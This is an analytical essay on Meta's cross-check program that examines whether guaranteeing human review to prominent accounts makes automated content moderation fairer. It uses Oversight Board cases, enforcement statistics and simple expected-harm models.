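# Whether reserving human review for high-reach accounts makes automated enforcement fairer

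## What does it mean to reserve human review for some accounts, and what would make enforcement fairer?

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what people may post. On the largest platforms, software does most of it. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to *How technology detects violations* by Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts daily, mostly without any person looking at them first. Some of those removals are mistakes. A human reviewer can catch a mistake before it does damage, but Meta has far too few reviewers to check every flagged post.

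Reserving human review for some accounts means guaranteeing them a second look by a person and leaving everyone else with whatever reviewer time remains. Under its cross-check program, Meta guaranteed this review to a list of accounts, many of which it chose for their prominence or commercial value. Whether the guarantee makes enforcement fairer depends on how posts are ordinarily handled, how scarce reviewers are, and which meaning of "fairer" is used.

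### One post's way through enforcement

In January 2022 the Facebook page of an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for women and girls. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes what happened next. The Board is a largely independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. A Facebook user started to report the post but did not finish the complaint. The initial click still triggered a classifier, a program trained to spot breaches of the rules, which flagged the post as a possible breach of Meta's ban on praising terrorist organisations and sent it to a human reviewer.

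Posts can also enter this process without a complaint, because Meta's software scans them as they appear. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or passing it to a human reviewer. Meta orders the reviewers' queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This order helps reviewers find violations, but it does little for people whom the software has wrongly accused, because posts that probably break no rule end up lower in the queue.

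A human reviewer who spoke Urdu read the newspaper's post as praise of the Taliban and removed it the same day. Meta also gave both the page and its administrator two strikes, one standard and one severe. A strike is a mark against an account that counts towards heavier penalties. The administrator could not publish new public posts for three days, and could not broadcast live or buy advertisements for a longer period. Under the current system, as described in the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a first strike usually brings only a warning and strikes expire after a year, but Meta disables an account that collects enough of them and may disable one immediately for a single grave violation.

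The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first. The post then went into another queue, which Meta uses to find its own wrongful removals. Nobody reviewed it there, because Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers assigned to that queue and its software had not given the post a high enough priority. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take most removals to the Oversight Board, which selects the cases it hears. Only after the Board selected this case did Meta conclude that its rules had allowed the post all along, because they permit news reporting about terrorist groups. Meta restored the post on February 25, about five weeks after removing it.

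That removal was a false positive, or wrongful removal, meaning a penalty on a post or account that broke none of the platform's own rules. If Meta correctly applies a bad rule, the result is not a false positive, so a program that prevents false positives does not prevent it.

A false negative is the opposite error, a post that breaks the rules but stays up. In a serious example from the Board's 2026 case, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed neither promptly and acted only after she had complained twice through employees she knew. She got a human review through personal connections, without being on any list, so the absence of a formal list does not guarantee equal treatment.

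Reach is the number of people who see a post or are likely to see it. Follower counts and fame are only rough measures of reach. The Hyderabad newspaper claims more than a million readers a day, yet about 300 people had viewed the post.

Prior review checks a decision before the penalty applies, while an appeal comes afterward, at the user's request. During an appeal the post is already down, so the wait harms a wrongly accused author, as it did the newspaper. Under cross-check's form of prior review, the flagged post stays visible until someone has checked it, so a wrongly accused author loses nothing, but a post that does break the rules keeps gathering views.

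### Cross-check in brief

Meta began its cross-check program in 2013, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Staff listed users and pages whose posts they thought were especially risky to remove by mistake, and a flagged post from a listed account got a second review before any penalty. Few outsiders knew how this worked until September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal used documents from former employee Frances Haugen to describe a system that exempted Meta's most influential users from normal moderation. Later that month Clegg (2021), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* that the company would ask the Board for advice. By October the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, very roughly one for every 4,500 of the three billion users Meta counted a year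 later. By then Meta had also begun to add a second review queue, open in principle to anyone's post, while listed accounts kept their guaranteed review. In December 2022 the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* found that the program served business concerns more directly than the human rights aims Meta had claimed for it, and made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Clegg reported that Meta would carry out 11 of them fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five.

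### How scarce a human check is

During the Oversight Board's inquiry in 2021 and 2022, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board calculated that if 99% of the decisions were right, Meta would still make a million mistakes a day. The Board assumed the 99% figure for this calculation, and nobody had measured it.

Against that million stood, in Meta's own words of 2021, "several thousand" cross-check reviews a day. Suppose the number was 5,000. If every one of those reviews happened to fall on a mistake, and every reviewer put the mistake right, cross-check would have corrected

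5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5%

of the day's errors. The real share must have been lower, because some reviews confirm that the post did break the rules. The million also includes false negatives, which cross-check could not correct, since it only ever reconsiders posts that Meta is about to penalise. If half of the million were wrongful removals (again a supposition), the ceiling for those would be 1%.

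Hiring more reviewers would let people review more decisions, though perhaps not many more. Meta's *Detecting violations*, an undated page, gives a workforce of over 15,000 reviewers. If 15,000 people split 100 million decisions a day, each would face about 6,700, or one every four seconds through an eight-hour shift with no breaks and no days off. The newspaper's post needed much more than four seconds to judge, and two Urdu speakers still got it wrong.

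These are historical figures, and Meta now publishes measurements that did not exist then. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten of all removals and less than one in a thousand of all posts. By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Neither percentage is comparable with the Board's 99%, which also covered wrong decisions to leave posts up.

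A count of mistakes is more useful here than a rate. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reported Meta's totals for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That is more than 570,000 a day, so 5,000 checks a day would reach fewer than one in a hundred, even if every check found a mistake. Reviewers have probably become scarcer since, as Meta hands more of the work to newer AI systems. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cited employees who said teams were at two-thirds or half of their former size.

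At these volumes, human checks cannot be the main remedy for mistakes. Changes to the software raise or lower the total far more. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a single bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. When a company allocates its few thousand checks, it is mostly deciding which users will have the mistakes against them caught.

### Four meanings of "fairer"

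Meta and the Oversight Board both appeal to fairness, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Meta's *False Positive Volume* presents the company's count of wrongful removals as a way to evaluate the fairness of its enforcement, which suggests that fewer mistakes make a system fairer, regardless of who suffers the ones that remain. The Board objected to cross-check largely because of which users it protected and which it did not. The debate involves at least four standards of fairness.

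Equal procedure requires every flagged post to go through the same steps, whoever wrote it. The Board had this standard in mind when it wrote that delaying enforcement for some speakers conflicted with the expectation that Meta will treat all users fairly, which Meta itself places under its value of "Dignity". The standard is easy to check by reading the procedure, but a platform can also easily meet it in a useless way, by giving nobody a second review.

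Equal risk means that everyone who keeps to the rules faces the same chance of a wrongful penalty. The procedure matters only for its results. The Hyderabad newspaper had the same right of appeal as an English-language paper, but that right is worth less where few reviewers read the language. To equalise the risk, a platform might have to treat people unequally, giving extra checks to those its software misreads most often. It would first have to identify them. Meta told the Board that it still needed "to centrally define which populations are under/over-enforced", so in 2022 it had no good way to show that its users faced equal risks, even if they did.

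Someone who cares about least total harm wants to minimize the combined damage from mistakes. That includes the author's loss, the loss to readers who never see a legitimate post, and the harm to people whom a rule-breaking post threatens or misleads while it stays up. Reach gets its importance from this standard, which Clegg relied on when he wrote that correct enforcement on high-visibility pages is "especially important given the number of people who could see it". The standard permits leaving the whole risk of error with users who have few followers, provided that total harm falls.

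The remaining standard treats human review as scarce and gives it to those with the strongest claim to it. Their speech might matter to the public, opponents might be trying to silence them by reporting their posts in bulk, or they might lose their livelihood along with the account. The Oversight Board used this reasoning when it advised that any list should include journalists, human rights defenders and people at high risk of wrongful removal, might include business partners, and should exclude those who repeatedly break the rules. Under this standard, a large following is some evidence of a claim, but a dissident with 200 followers can have a stronger one than a singer with 200 million. The difficulty is that the company ranking the claims has interests of its own.

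An invented example shows how a policy can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A platform's software flags 1,000 posts in a day. Ten come from famous accounts, and each would reach 100,000 people. The other 990 come from ordinary accounts, and each would reach 100. In both groups one flag in ten is wrong, so without review the software would wrongly remove one post from a famous account and 99 from ordinary ones. Reviewers can check ten posts, and they never make mistakes. The platform can have them check the ten posts from famous accounts or ten chosen at random from all 1,000.

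| | Checks for famous accounts | Checks by lot (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals prevented | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a flagged famous post is wrongly removed | 0% | 9.9% |
| Chance that a flagged ordinary post is wrongly removed | 10% | 9.9% |
| Viewers who keep a legitimate post | 100,000 | about 1,100 |

Both policies prevent the same number of mistakes. Reserving the checks spares about ninety times as many viewers a loss, which greatly reduces total harm, but it gives up both equal procedure and equal risk. Ordinary users lose very little, because their risk is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than under the lottery. Someone who objects to the list on their behalf must be objecting to something other than the size of their loss. The list can also miss the post with the strongest claim. If one of the 99 ordinary posts gives the address of a flood shelter, it has no chance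 of being checked under the list, compared with one in a hundred under the lottery.

The gain in the last row also depends on the checks being instant. Nine of the ten famous posts break the rules, and if they stay up until a reviewer is free, as under cross-check, their combined audience is 900,000.

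## How did Meta decide which posts a person would check?

Meta used both a list and an algorithm to choose posts for human review, and gave priority to posts selected through the list. The fullest account of this system comes from the Oversight Board, which asked Meta 74 questions during its inquiry and got full answers to 58.

After software or a reviewer judged that a post broke the rules, Meta's systems ran up to three checks before any penalty took effect. They first checked for a standing exemption that would cancel the penalty. If there was none, they checked whether the account was on a list that guaranteed human review. If it wasn't, an algorithm called the cross-check ranker scored the post. Meta delayed the penalty and queued the post for review if the score was high enough, and otherwise applied the penalty immediately. Immediate penalties were by far the most common result because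 Meta could review only a tiny share of flagged posts.

About a tenth of the ordinary posts subject to enforcement were ineligible for cross-check because the program did not yet cover certain formats, such as reels and podcasts. Government requests to remove a post also bypassed the program. Specialist teams handled these requests and could take down even a listed account's post without waiting for cross-check review.

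### Who was on the list

By the time of the Board's inquiry, Meta sorted the entries on its lists into six categories.

| Category | Who might be in it |
|---|---|
| Civic and government | Politicians, ministries, advocacy groups |
| Significant world events | An athlete during the Olympic Games |
| Media, businesses, communities and creators | News publishers, musicians, large advertisers |
| Historically over-enforced | Accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake |
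| Legal and regulatory | Accounts where a mistake could put Meta at legal risk, for example during a lawsuit |
| Under review | Accounts whose posts Meta was still deliberating about |

Meta guaranteed a check to accounts in these categories for several reasons. It listed some accounts because its systems kept misjudging them, and some dissidents because opponents might report their posts in bulk. In its explanation of the program, Meta wrote that it listed high-value advertisers partly "to protect revenue". From the early years, the criteria staff used included an account's type, subject matter and number of followers.

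Besides considering whether an account fit a category, Meta gave each listed account a tag and graded the tags partly by how senior an executive would have to get involved if it penalised the account by mistake. The highest grade, "extremely high severity", was for mistakes that could reach the chief executive or the chief operating officer. The Oversight Board concluded that a key purpose of the list was to avoid provoking people who could contact senior executives directly or cause a public controversy that those executives would have to deal with.

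This matters for the argument from reach because the two standards can favor different accounts. They often overlap, since an account with a hundred million followers probably has a manager who can get through to Meta. But a minister with a modest following and an executive's phone number could get a higher grade than a gardening page with two million readers and no contacts at the company. If Meta had built the list purely to protect audiences, the gardening page would come first.

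Accounts in the United States and Canada made up 20% of the entries on the list and produced 42% of the posts that went through list-based review, although only 9% of Facebook's monthly users lived there. Meta's revenue per user was also highest in those two countries, at about twelve times the figure for Asia-Pacific. The Board saw a financial incentive in this pattern. Part of the gap could have another cause, such as more internationally prominent accounts in North America, but Meta did not give the Board enough detail about the entries to determine this.

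### Up to five reviews before a penalty

A flagged post from a listed account could go through five reviews before Meta penalised it. The original flag counted as the first. The post then went to a regional team, whose reviewers knew the language and politics of a particular market. If the regional reviewer agreed that the post broke the rules, it went to the Early Response Team, the first team that could authorise a penalty against a listed account. This team knew the rules better but had no regional or language expertise, and relied on the regional team's translations and notes. In difficult cases it could consult policy specialists and the local public policy, communications and legal teams. The last possible review was by Meta's global leadership.

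Any one of these reviewers could clear the post, which ended the process and left the post up. Meta could impose a penalty only if every reviewer found a violation. The table shows what would happen to posts that software had already flagged if each reviewer misjudged one post in ten, whether or not it broke the rules, and the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

| People who must agree before a penalty | Legitimate posts wrongly removed | Rule-breaking posts wrongly cleared |
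|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% |

Each added review protects users who followed the rules but also gives those who broke them another chance to avoid enforcement. Both effects would be weaker in practice because reviewers' errors are not independent, especially when the Early Response Team works from the regional team's notes. Meta knowingly accepted this tradeoff. It told the Board that preventing false positives in cross-check generally mattered more than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, citing "the perception of censorship".

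The later reviewers also had powers that ordinary reviewers lack. The Early Response Team could apply rules that depend on context, such as whether a remark about the police amounts to a threat. It could also leave up a post that broke a rule if the post was newsworthy or if removing it would defeat the rule's purpose. Only about one flagged post in 10,000 reached reviewers with these powers through cross-check, but Meta could not remove a listed account's post until it had reached them. Cross-check reviewers apply the same written Community Standards as everyone else, as Meta maintains, but most users never reach a reviewer who can apply all of them.

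### How the ranker chose among everyone else

Ranked review was Meta's route to a second look for accounts on no list. Meta opened it to some users in 2021 and to all of them in early 2022. The ranker scored each flagged post on five inputs:

- topic sensitivity, meaning how contentious the subject is or how much attention it is getting at the moment
- the severity of the penalty that Meta is about to apply
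- the probability that the flag is a false positive
- predicted reach
- the sensitivity of the account, which Meta based largely on the same lists it used for guaranteed review.

The Oversight Board found that Meta gave the most weight to topic sensitivity and account sensitivity when choosing which posts a person would check. Meta also considered the probability of error, predicted reach and the severity of the penalty. If it had wanted only to correct as many mistakes as possible, it would have relied on the probability of error. If it had wanted to limit the total harm from wrongful removals, it would have combined that probability with reach and severity.

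Account sensitivity depended partly on how senior an executive a mistake would reach, so executive seniority influenced this queue too. Ranked review was open to every user, but an account on no list presumably scored low on sensitivity. This put ordinary users at a disadvantage on one of the two inputs that counted most.

Topic sensitivity could create a different disadvantage, because software generally has to understand a post's language to tell that its subject is contentious. The Board worried that Meta had invested less in training its systems for less widely spoken languages and less profitable markets, and that the ranker might therefore overlook important posts in those languages and markets. It had no measurements of how often this happened.

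### What happened when reviewers ran short

Both kinds of post went to the same regional teams. Reviewers had to check posts from listed accounts first and used whatever time was left for ranked posts. Meta also sometimes sent ranked posts to outside contractors. The Early Response Team looked at a ranked post only if it had finished its work on listed accounts, so a contractor or regional reviewer usually made the final decision on ranked posts.

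According to Meta, ranked review accounted for a large majority of cross-check reviews in late 2021, although listed accounts were guaranteed review. The ranker selected from the posts of billions of people, whereas the list covered fewer than a million accounts. The guarantee determined whose posts would go unreviewed when there was too much work.

Suppose a regional team can review 100 posts a day and gets no help from contractors. On a normal day, listed accounts produce 30 flagged posts and the ranker selects another 150. The reviewers check all 30 and then 70 of the 150, so a ranked post has a 47% chance of a human check. During an election, listed politicians and news outlets produce 60 flagged posts a day. Each extra listed post takes the place of a ranked one, so the reviewers can check only 40 of the 150 ranked posts, and the chance falls to 27%.

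The shortage also affected the two groups differently. A listed account's post stayed up until someone reviewed it, often for days. A ranked post stayed up for two to four days before it "timed out", meaning Meta removed it from the queue and applied the original penalty without a second review. A post did not necessarily move forward by waiting, because the ranker kept adding newer posts, some with higher scores.

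A lack of reviewers therefore produced false negatives among listed accounts and false positives among everyone else. There were probably many false positives, since most of the ranked posts that people did review were within the rules. Timing out was better for the author than immediate removal, because posts get most of their views early and a legitimate post removed on the third day had probably reached much of its audience. But the author still lost the post and could get a strike.

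### The same post from two accounts

Suppose someone paints a racist slogan on the front door of a block of flats. Two neighbours post the same photograph of it, with the same caption condemning the slogan. One is a television presenter whose account is on the list, and the other is a bus driver whose account is not. A classifier flags both posts as hate speech. Meta told the Board that it had made this kind of mistake, wrongly removing posts by people who shared hateful messages to condemn them.

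The presenter's photograph stays up, and people can keep liking and sharing it. A regional reviewer reads the caption, sees the presenter is condemning the slogan, and closes the case. If that reviewer misunderstands the caption, the Early Response Team looks at the post and may correct the mistake. The presenter may never learn anything happened, because Meta did not tell people they were on the list.

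The driver's photograph goes to the ranker. The topic may score highly if the graffiti is in the news, but the predicted audience is small and the account isn't on any list. The total score will most likely be too low for review, in which case Meta removes the photograph at once and the driver can appeal. If the score is high enough, the photograph stays up while it waits for a reviewer. A reviewer who understands the caption will clear it, but one who misunderstands it will remove it, and that decision will probably be final. If no reviewer gets to it in time, Meta removes it.

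If both neighbours had posted the photograph to praise the slogan, Meta would probably have removed the driver's post immediately, as it should have. The presenter's post would normally have stayed up, visible to its larger audience, until a regional reviewer and then the Early Response Team had both confirmed the violation.

### Penalties that Meta blocked outright

Meta's systems first looked for standing exemptions called "technical corrections", a practice that press reports have called whitelisting. A technical correction automatically cancels one kind of penalty for one account, without any review. In its response to the Board's recommendations, Meta gave the example of reputable publishers whose frequent posting its spam classifier mistakes for spam. With a correction in place, the classifier can still flag such a publisher, but no penalty follows. If the publisher posts hate speech,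 the correction does not apply, and the post moves on to the ordinary cross-check steps.

List-based review delays a penalty until people have judged the post, and they may still apply it. Under a technical correction, nobody judges the post, so Meta won't remove it for the exempted violation even if the account is guilty. This can be sensible for an account that a classifier regularly gets wrong, because it prevents repeated mistakes without using reviewer time. But Meta may not notice if a publisher exempted from spam enforcement starts sending spam.

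When it briefed the Oversight Board, Meta was applying about 1,000 technical corrections a day, mainly for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation. In September 2022 it reported four active corrections, presumably four types of exemption that each covered a number of accounts. Meta did not tell the Board how many accounts benefited or what kind they were. It admitted that it had controlled the practice poorly in the past. Different teams had given the same account different exemptions, which together shielded some accounts from a wide range of penalties. The Board recommended that Meta audit every blocked penalty, which it thought feasible at 1,000 a day, and forbid exemptions for severe violations.

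### The program since 2022

Meta reduced its list of technical corrections by 55% after setting clearer criteria for them, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). A reader of The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* could easily conclude that Meta had halved the cross-check list instead. The cut did not take guaranteed human review away from anyone. Meta's explanation of cross-check, updated in November 2024, still gives the 2021 figure of about 660,000 accounts with that guarantee.

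Meta also told the Board in 2023 that it had cleared the backlog of posts from listed accounts. For 90% of the review jobs created in the first half of that year, resolution took 96% less time than in the second half of 2022. This figure excludes the other 10% of jobs, which may include the longest waits.

In April 2024 Meta renamed its list-based review from Early Response Secondary Review to Sensitive Entity Secondary Review (SSR). The new name describes the program better, since an account still qualifies by being "sensitive". Posts still go to a regional team and then to more specialised reviewers.

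Two of Meta's answers to the Board could narrow the gap between listed and unlisted accounts. Meta wrote that it already removed some posts of "extremely high severity" before the extra review, so the promise to leave a listed account's post up had exceptions. It also said it would explore, but did not commit to, a time limit for listed accounts when volumes surged, after which the earlier decision would apply, as it does in ranked review. With such a limit, a shortage of reviewers would affect listed accounts too.

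More recent changes concern who reviews posts. In March 2025, the cross-check teams asked the Board how they could cover more users (Turner, 2025, *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta responded by investing more in a separate system that seeks agreement among several reviewers, and kept highly sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism, with its most specialised staff. In an appendix published in March 2026, Meta said it would begin training regional language specialists to apply some of the rules it had left to policy experts. Posts could then be reviewed more fully by someone who reads the original language, without waiting for the Early Response Team.

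The same appendix shows that Meta had not separated accounts it lists for business reasons from those it lists to protect public debate. It had promised in 2023 to separate them wherever possible. At the end of 2025 it was still assessing whether it could, and said it would reconsider once the program reached "a steady state". So a journalist and an advertiser can still compete for the same reviewers.

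Outsiders cannot examine the list to see how that competition turns out. Meta does not confirm whether a particular account is on it. The Oversight Board asked for the list repeatedly and after almost five months received a version without names, which gave little more than each entry's type, country and language and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, even the country and language were missing and neither label applied, so the Board could not tell why Meta was protecting them. Meta has named the ranker's inputs but has not published their exact weights or the score a post needs. It has also declined to report how many views violating posts collect while they await review.

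Meta now collects more of this information internally. According to the appendix, Meta's systems can track how well cross-check prevents false positives, and staff were checking the figures before deciding which to make public. Meta promised the Board an update on its publication plans in the second half of 2026.

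## Does a mistake cost more when the account has a large audience?

A wrongful removal hurts the people who would have read the post as well as its author, so a mistake harms more people when the account has a large audience. Meta gives this as one of its reasons for cross-check, arguing that mistakes against pages with large followings harm "the significant number of users who follow them" and that a mistake against a very large Facebook group can affect hundreds of thousands or millions of people. The Oversight Board accepted the principle. Freedom of expression under international human rights law includes the right to seek and receive information, so a system that prevents wrongful removals also protects readers.

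A mistaken removal can do much more harm when the post is urgent. When the Board asked what might go wrong without list-based review, Meta officials said its absence could impede the flow of information during a natural disaster or political upheaval. If Meta removes a flood warning and restores it on appeal two days later, the warning comes too late for the readers who needed it. Only a check before removal can help them, and a platform that can do few such checks has an obvious reason to use them on posts that many people are waiting to read.

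### Two suspensions before an election

No Kings is a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. On October 17, 2026, its supporters held thousands of events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reported that the coalition's Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the protests. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not post to it until after 5 p.m.

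Meta apologised that evening and blamed an automated system that reacts to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Meta said instead that its security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, an AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that its automated protections had wrongly taken the account down (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*).

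Ninety minutes is very quick for a Meta appeal; the Hyderabad newspaper waited five weeks. But the No Kings account was offline during the hours when it mattered most, and no appeal could recover that time. A check before the suspension might have prevented the loss entirely. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why the No Kings accounts were not in cross-check. The case is a strong recent example of what prior review for prominent accounts is supposed to prevent, but it also shows that such review protects only the accounts that someone at Meta has thought to list.

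Ten days later, and a week before the election, Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, was holding a rally in Osceola County, Florida, which has a large Puerto Rican community. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that her campaign was posting from the event when Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an account the campaign created to reach Latino voters. Instagram told the campaign that the account had broken its rules on "account integrity". The campaign had almost six months to appeal, until April 25, 2027, but the account's main purpose would end with the election in seven days. The account was back online by early the next morning, and Meta again blamed an error in its systems.

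This account addressed only part of one state's electorate, so it presumably had a much smaller audience than No Kings. Its suspension mattered because of who its followers were and how soon they would vote, which a follower count doesn't measure. Both cases are good reasons to consider what readers lose from a mistake, but the timing contributed at least as much to the harm as the size of the audience did.

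### What a check is worth, and what to do while waiting for it

A large audience might justify having a person check a flagged post, and might also justify leaving the post up until then. Cross-check does both for listed accounts, but a good argument for the check may not justify leaving the post up in the meantime.

Let p be the chance that a flagged post is innocent, meaning that it breaks no rule. Let F be the cost of removing the post if it is innocent, and K the cost of leaving it up if it is not. A platform that removes every such post without a check does harm only when the post was innocent, so the average cost is pF. If it leaves every such post up, the average cost is (1 − p)K. Removal is therefore the better default when

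pF < (1 − p)K.

A reviewer who decides instantly and never makes a mistake would let the platform keep the innocent posts and remove the others, avoiding both expected losses. Without the reviewer, the platform would choose the default with the smaller expected loss, so the check is worth the smaller of pF and (1 − p)K. When the platform is already almost sure of the answer, p is close to zero or one, and a check is worth very little.

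For many posts, both costs depend on how many people see them. Suppose a post would reach A people. Each person who misses it if it is legitimate loses f, and each person who sees it if it breaks the rules adds k to the harm. Then F = fA and K = kA, and the condition for removal becomes

pfA < (1 − p)kA.

Audience size, A, multiplies the expected harm of both removing the post and leaving it up, so it doesn't affect whether removal is the better default. That depends on how likely the post is to be innocent and how bad each kind of mistake is per viewer. But the value of the check is A times the smaller of pf and (1 − p)k, so it doubles whenever the audience doubles.

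Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake. If wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving it up each do one unit of harm per viewer, then removing a post that would reach 100,000 people does 10,000 units of harm on average, and leaving it up does 90,000. For a post that would reach 100 people, the figures are 10 and 90. A check therefore prevents a thousand times as much harm for the larger audience, which is the whole case for reach-based review. But if nobody is free to check, the platform should remove both posts.

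In practice, review takes time, and posts collect views while they wait. Let s be the share of a post's eventual views that come before the reviewer decides. If Meta leaves the post up during review, the expected harm is (1 − p)sK, from violating posts that people see before Meta removes them. If Meta hides the post during review, the expected harm is psF, from innocent posts that miss that share of their audience. Both harms are multiplied by s, so the delay cancels out of the comparison, as the audience did. The table gives the expected harm for a post that would reach 100,000 people, if 90% of its views come before the decision.

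| What the platform does | If 10% of such posts are innocent | If 80% are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the post without a check | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Leaves it up without a check | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Leaves it up until someone has checked | 81,000 | 18,000 |
| Hides it until someone has checked | 9,000 | 72,000 |
| Checks it instantly | 0 | 0 |

When most flagged posts break the rules, leaving them up during a slow check does eight times as much harm as removing them without one. Holding back the penalty is clearly right when most flags are wrong. For a post that would reach 100 people, every figure in the table is a thousandth of the size, but the options rank in the same order.

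According to figures Meta gave the Oversight Board, the share of flagged posts from listed accounts that reviewers found to be within the rules varied from 30% to 90% over a single year. If wrongly hiding a post does as much harm as wrongly leaving one up, Meta should have hidden flagged posts during review when the share was near 30% and left them up when it was near 90%. With rare exceptions, Meta left them up all year.

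Leaving posts up when only one in ten is innocent is defensible only if missing a legitimate post is more than nine times as bad, for each viewer, as seeing one that breaks the rules. That is plausible for a news report that software has mistaken for spam, but very hard to believe for intimate images published without the subject's consent. The judgement depends on the rule and the kind of post, so it applies equally to accounts of every size.

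### Costs that do not grow with the audience

F and K don't always grow with the audience, as we have assumed so far. Someone who sells cakes through Instagram loses orders when Meta suspends the account. Someone else may lose the only copies of photographs of a parent who has died. These losses can be as large for a person with 100 followers as for a celebrity, and perhaps larger, since a celebrity usually has other ways to earn money and reach people.

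Suppose a wrongful suspension does 5,000 units of harm to any owner, plus one unit for each viewer, and that one flagged account in ten is innocent. With an audience of 100,000, suspending the account without a check now does 10,500 units of harm on average instead of 10,000, which is still far less than the 90,000 from leaving it up. With an audience of 100, the average harm from suspension rises from 10 to 510, while the harm from leaving the account up stays at 90. For any account with an audience below 625, the better default therefore changes from suspending it to leaving it up until someone has checked.

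Cross-check did roughly the opposite, delaying penalties for listed accounts and applying them immediately to most others. The contrast is often weaker in practice than in the example, because some of the harm from a violation can be the same whatever the size of the audience. If a post gives a woman's home address and urges people to attack her, one reader may be enough to cause that harm, so the platform should remove the post however few followers the author has. The author's losses that don't depend on audience size come mainly from suspensions. A platform can limit both kinds of harm by hiding the suspect post immediately and waiting for a check before closing the account.

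A large audience is a reason to hold back a penalty when only the harm from a wrongful penalty grows with the audience. Meta's second explanation for suspending No Kings was that a tool appeared to be reading other people's pages too fast. Any harm from that would not depend on how many people follow the account. Suppose the suspected harm is a fixed 10,000 units, a wrongful suspension does one unit of harm per viewer, and one such flag in ten is wrong. Suspending the account then does average harm equal to a tenth of its audience, while leaving it up does an average of 9,000 units. Waiting is therefore better for an account with more than 90,000 viewers.

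The Oversight Board gave a similar example, a business page that Meta wrongly penalises for uploading pictures much faster than an ordinary person would. Such flags concern an account's behaviour, which its followers may never notice. With hate speech or an intimate image, every additional follower is another person who might see the violation. Delaying enforcement, as cross-check does, therefore suits technical flags against large accounts much better than flags about a post's content.

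### Whether followers predict a post's reach

Even where reach matters, the relevant measure is the reach of the particular post, which can differ widely from the account's follower count. The Hyderabad newspaper's post had reached only a tiny part of the newspaper's claimed readership. A post can also reach far more people than follow the account. Meta's examples of people it might add to the list include a user whose live video of police violence is going viral. A bystander who films something important may have had only 80 followers that morning. Meta can list the bystander only after noticing the video, and by then its software may already have removed the video. A post in a very large group can also have a large audience even if the person posting has hardly any followers.

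Meta's cross-check ranker already forecasts the reach of individual posts, so the company does not need to rely on follower counts. Meta also told the Oversight Board about a program called High Risk Early Review Operations, in which people review posts that its systems expect to go viral. The program is meant to catch violations early, but Meta could use the same forecasts to identify which mistaken removals would keep a post from the most readers.

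Follower counts are still useful because software may flag a post seconds after it appears, before anyone has had time to share it, when the size of the account is one of the few clues to how far the post will spread. Some accounts also have fairly steady audiences. Meta audited most of its list every year but audited a small group of former officials and other civic figures on it only every three years, citing "the consistency of their reach and newsworthiness". But an account with a steady average can have many posts that hardly anyone reads, and under list-based review Meta guarantees a check for those too. The Oversight Board said that follower count could be a legitimate proxy for public interest in what someone says, but that neither fame nor followers should be the only criterion. The argument from reach supports using follower count as one input to a forecast for each post, but not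 giving an account a permanent guarantee of review because its posts are usually popular.

### How long flagged posts stayed up

Meta left listed accounts' posts up while they awaited review, which would have done little harm if the review had taken minutes. Its internal targets for the regional teams ranged from 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the possible violation was, and the whole process took longer. Meta told the Oversight Board that list-based review took more than five days on average to reach a final decision between March 2021 and February 2022. The average was about 12 days for posts by users in the United States and about 17 days for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

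Meta told the Board that "most views happen when content is fresh", but did not say how quickly views accumulate. Suppose that a post gets half of its remaining views each day. It then has 29% of its eventual views after 12 hours, 97% after five days and practically all of them after 12 days. Suppose also that one flagged post in ten is innocent, and that removing an innocent post does as much harm as letting a violating one get all its views. Waiting for review then does more harm than removing every flagged post immediately once the posts have had more than a ninth of their eventual views. That takes about four hours, and Meta's shortest review target was 12.

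A few very long waits can raise these averages a great deal, and the Board asked Meta to publish medians as well. Meta also explained that the posts it considered least harmful waited longest, with possible spam reviewed after possible hate speech. If seeing a piece of spam is only a tenth as bad as missing a legitimate post, leaving flagged posts up is slightly better than removing them, even when nine in ten are spam and the wait is long. The averages alone therefore do not prove that the delays did great harm, but they do show that for anything more serious than spam, the check usually came too late to limit the audience.

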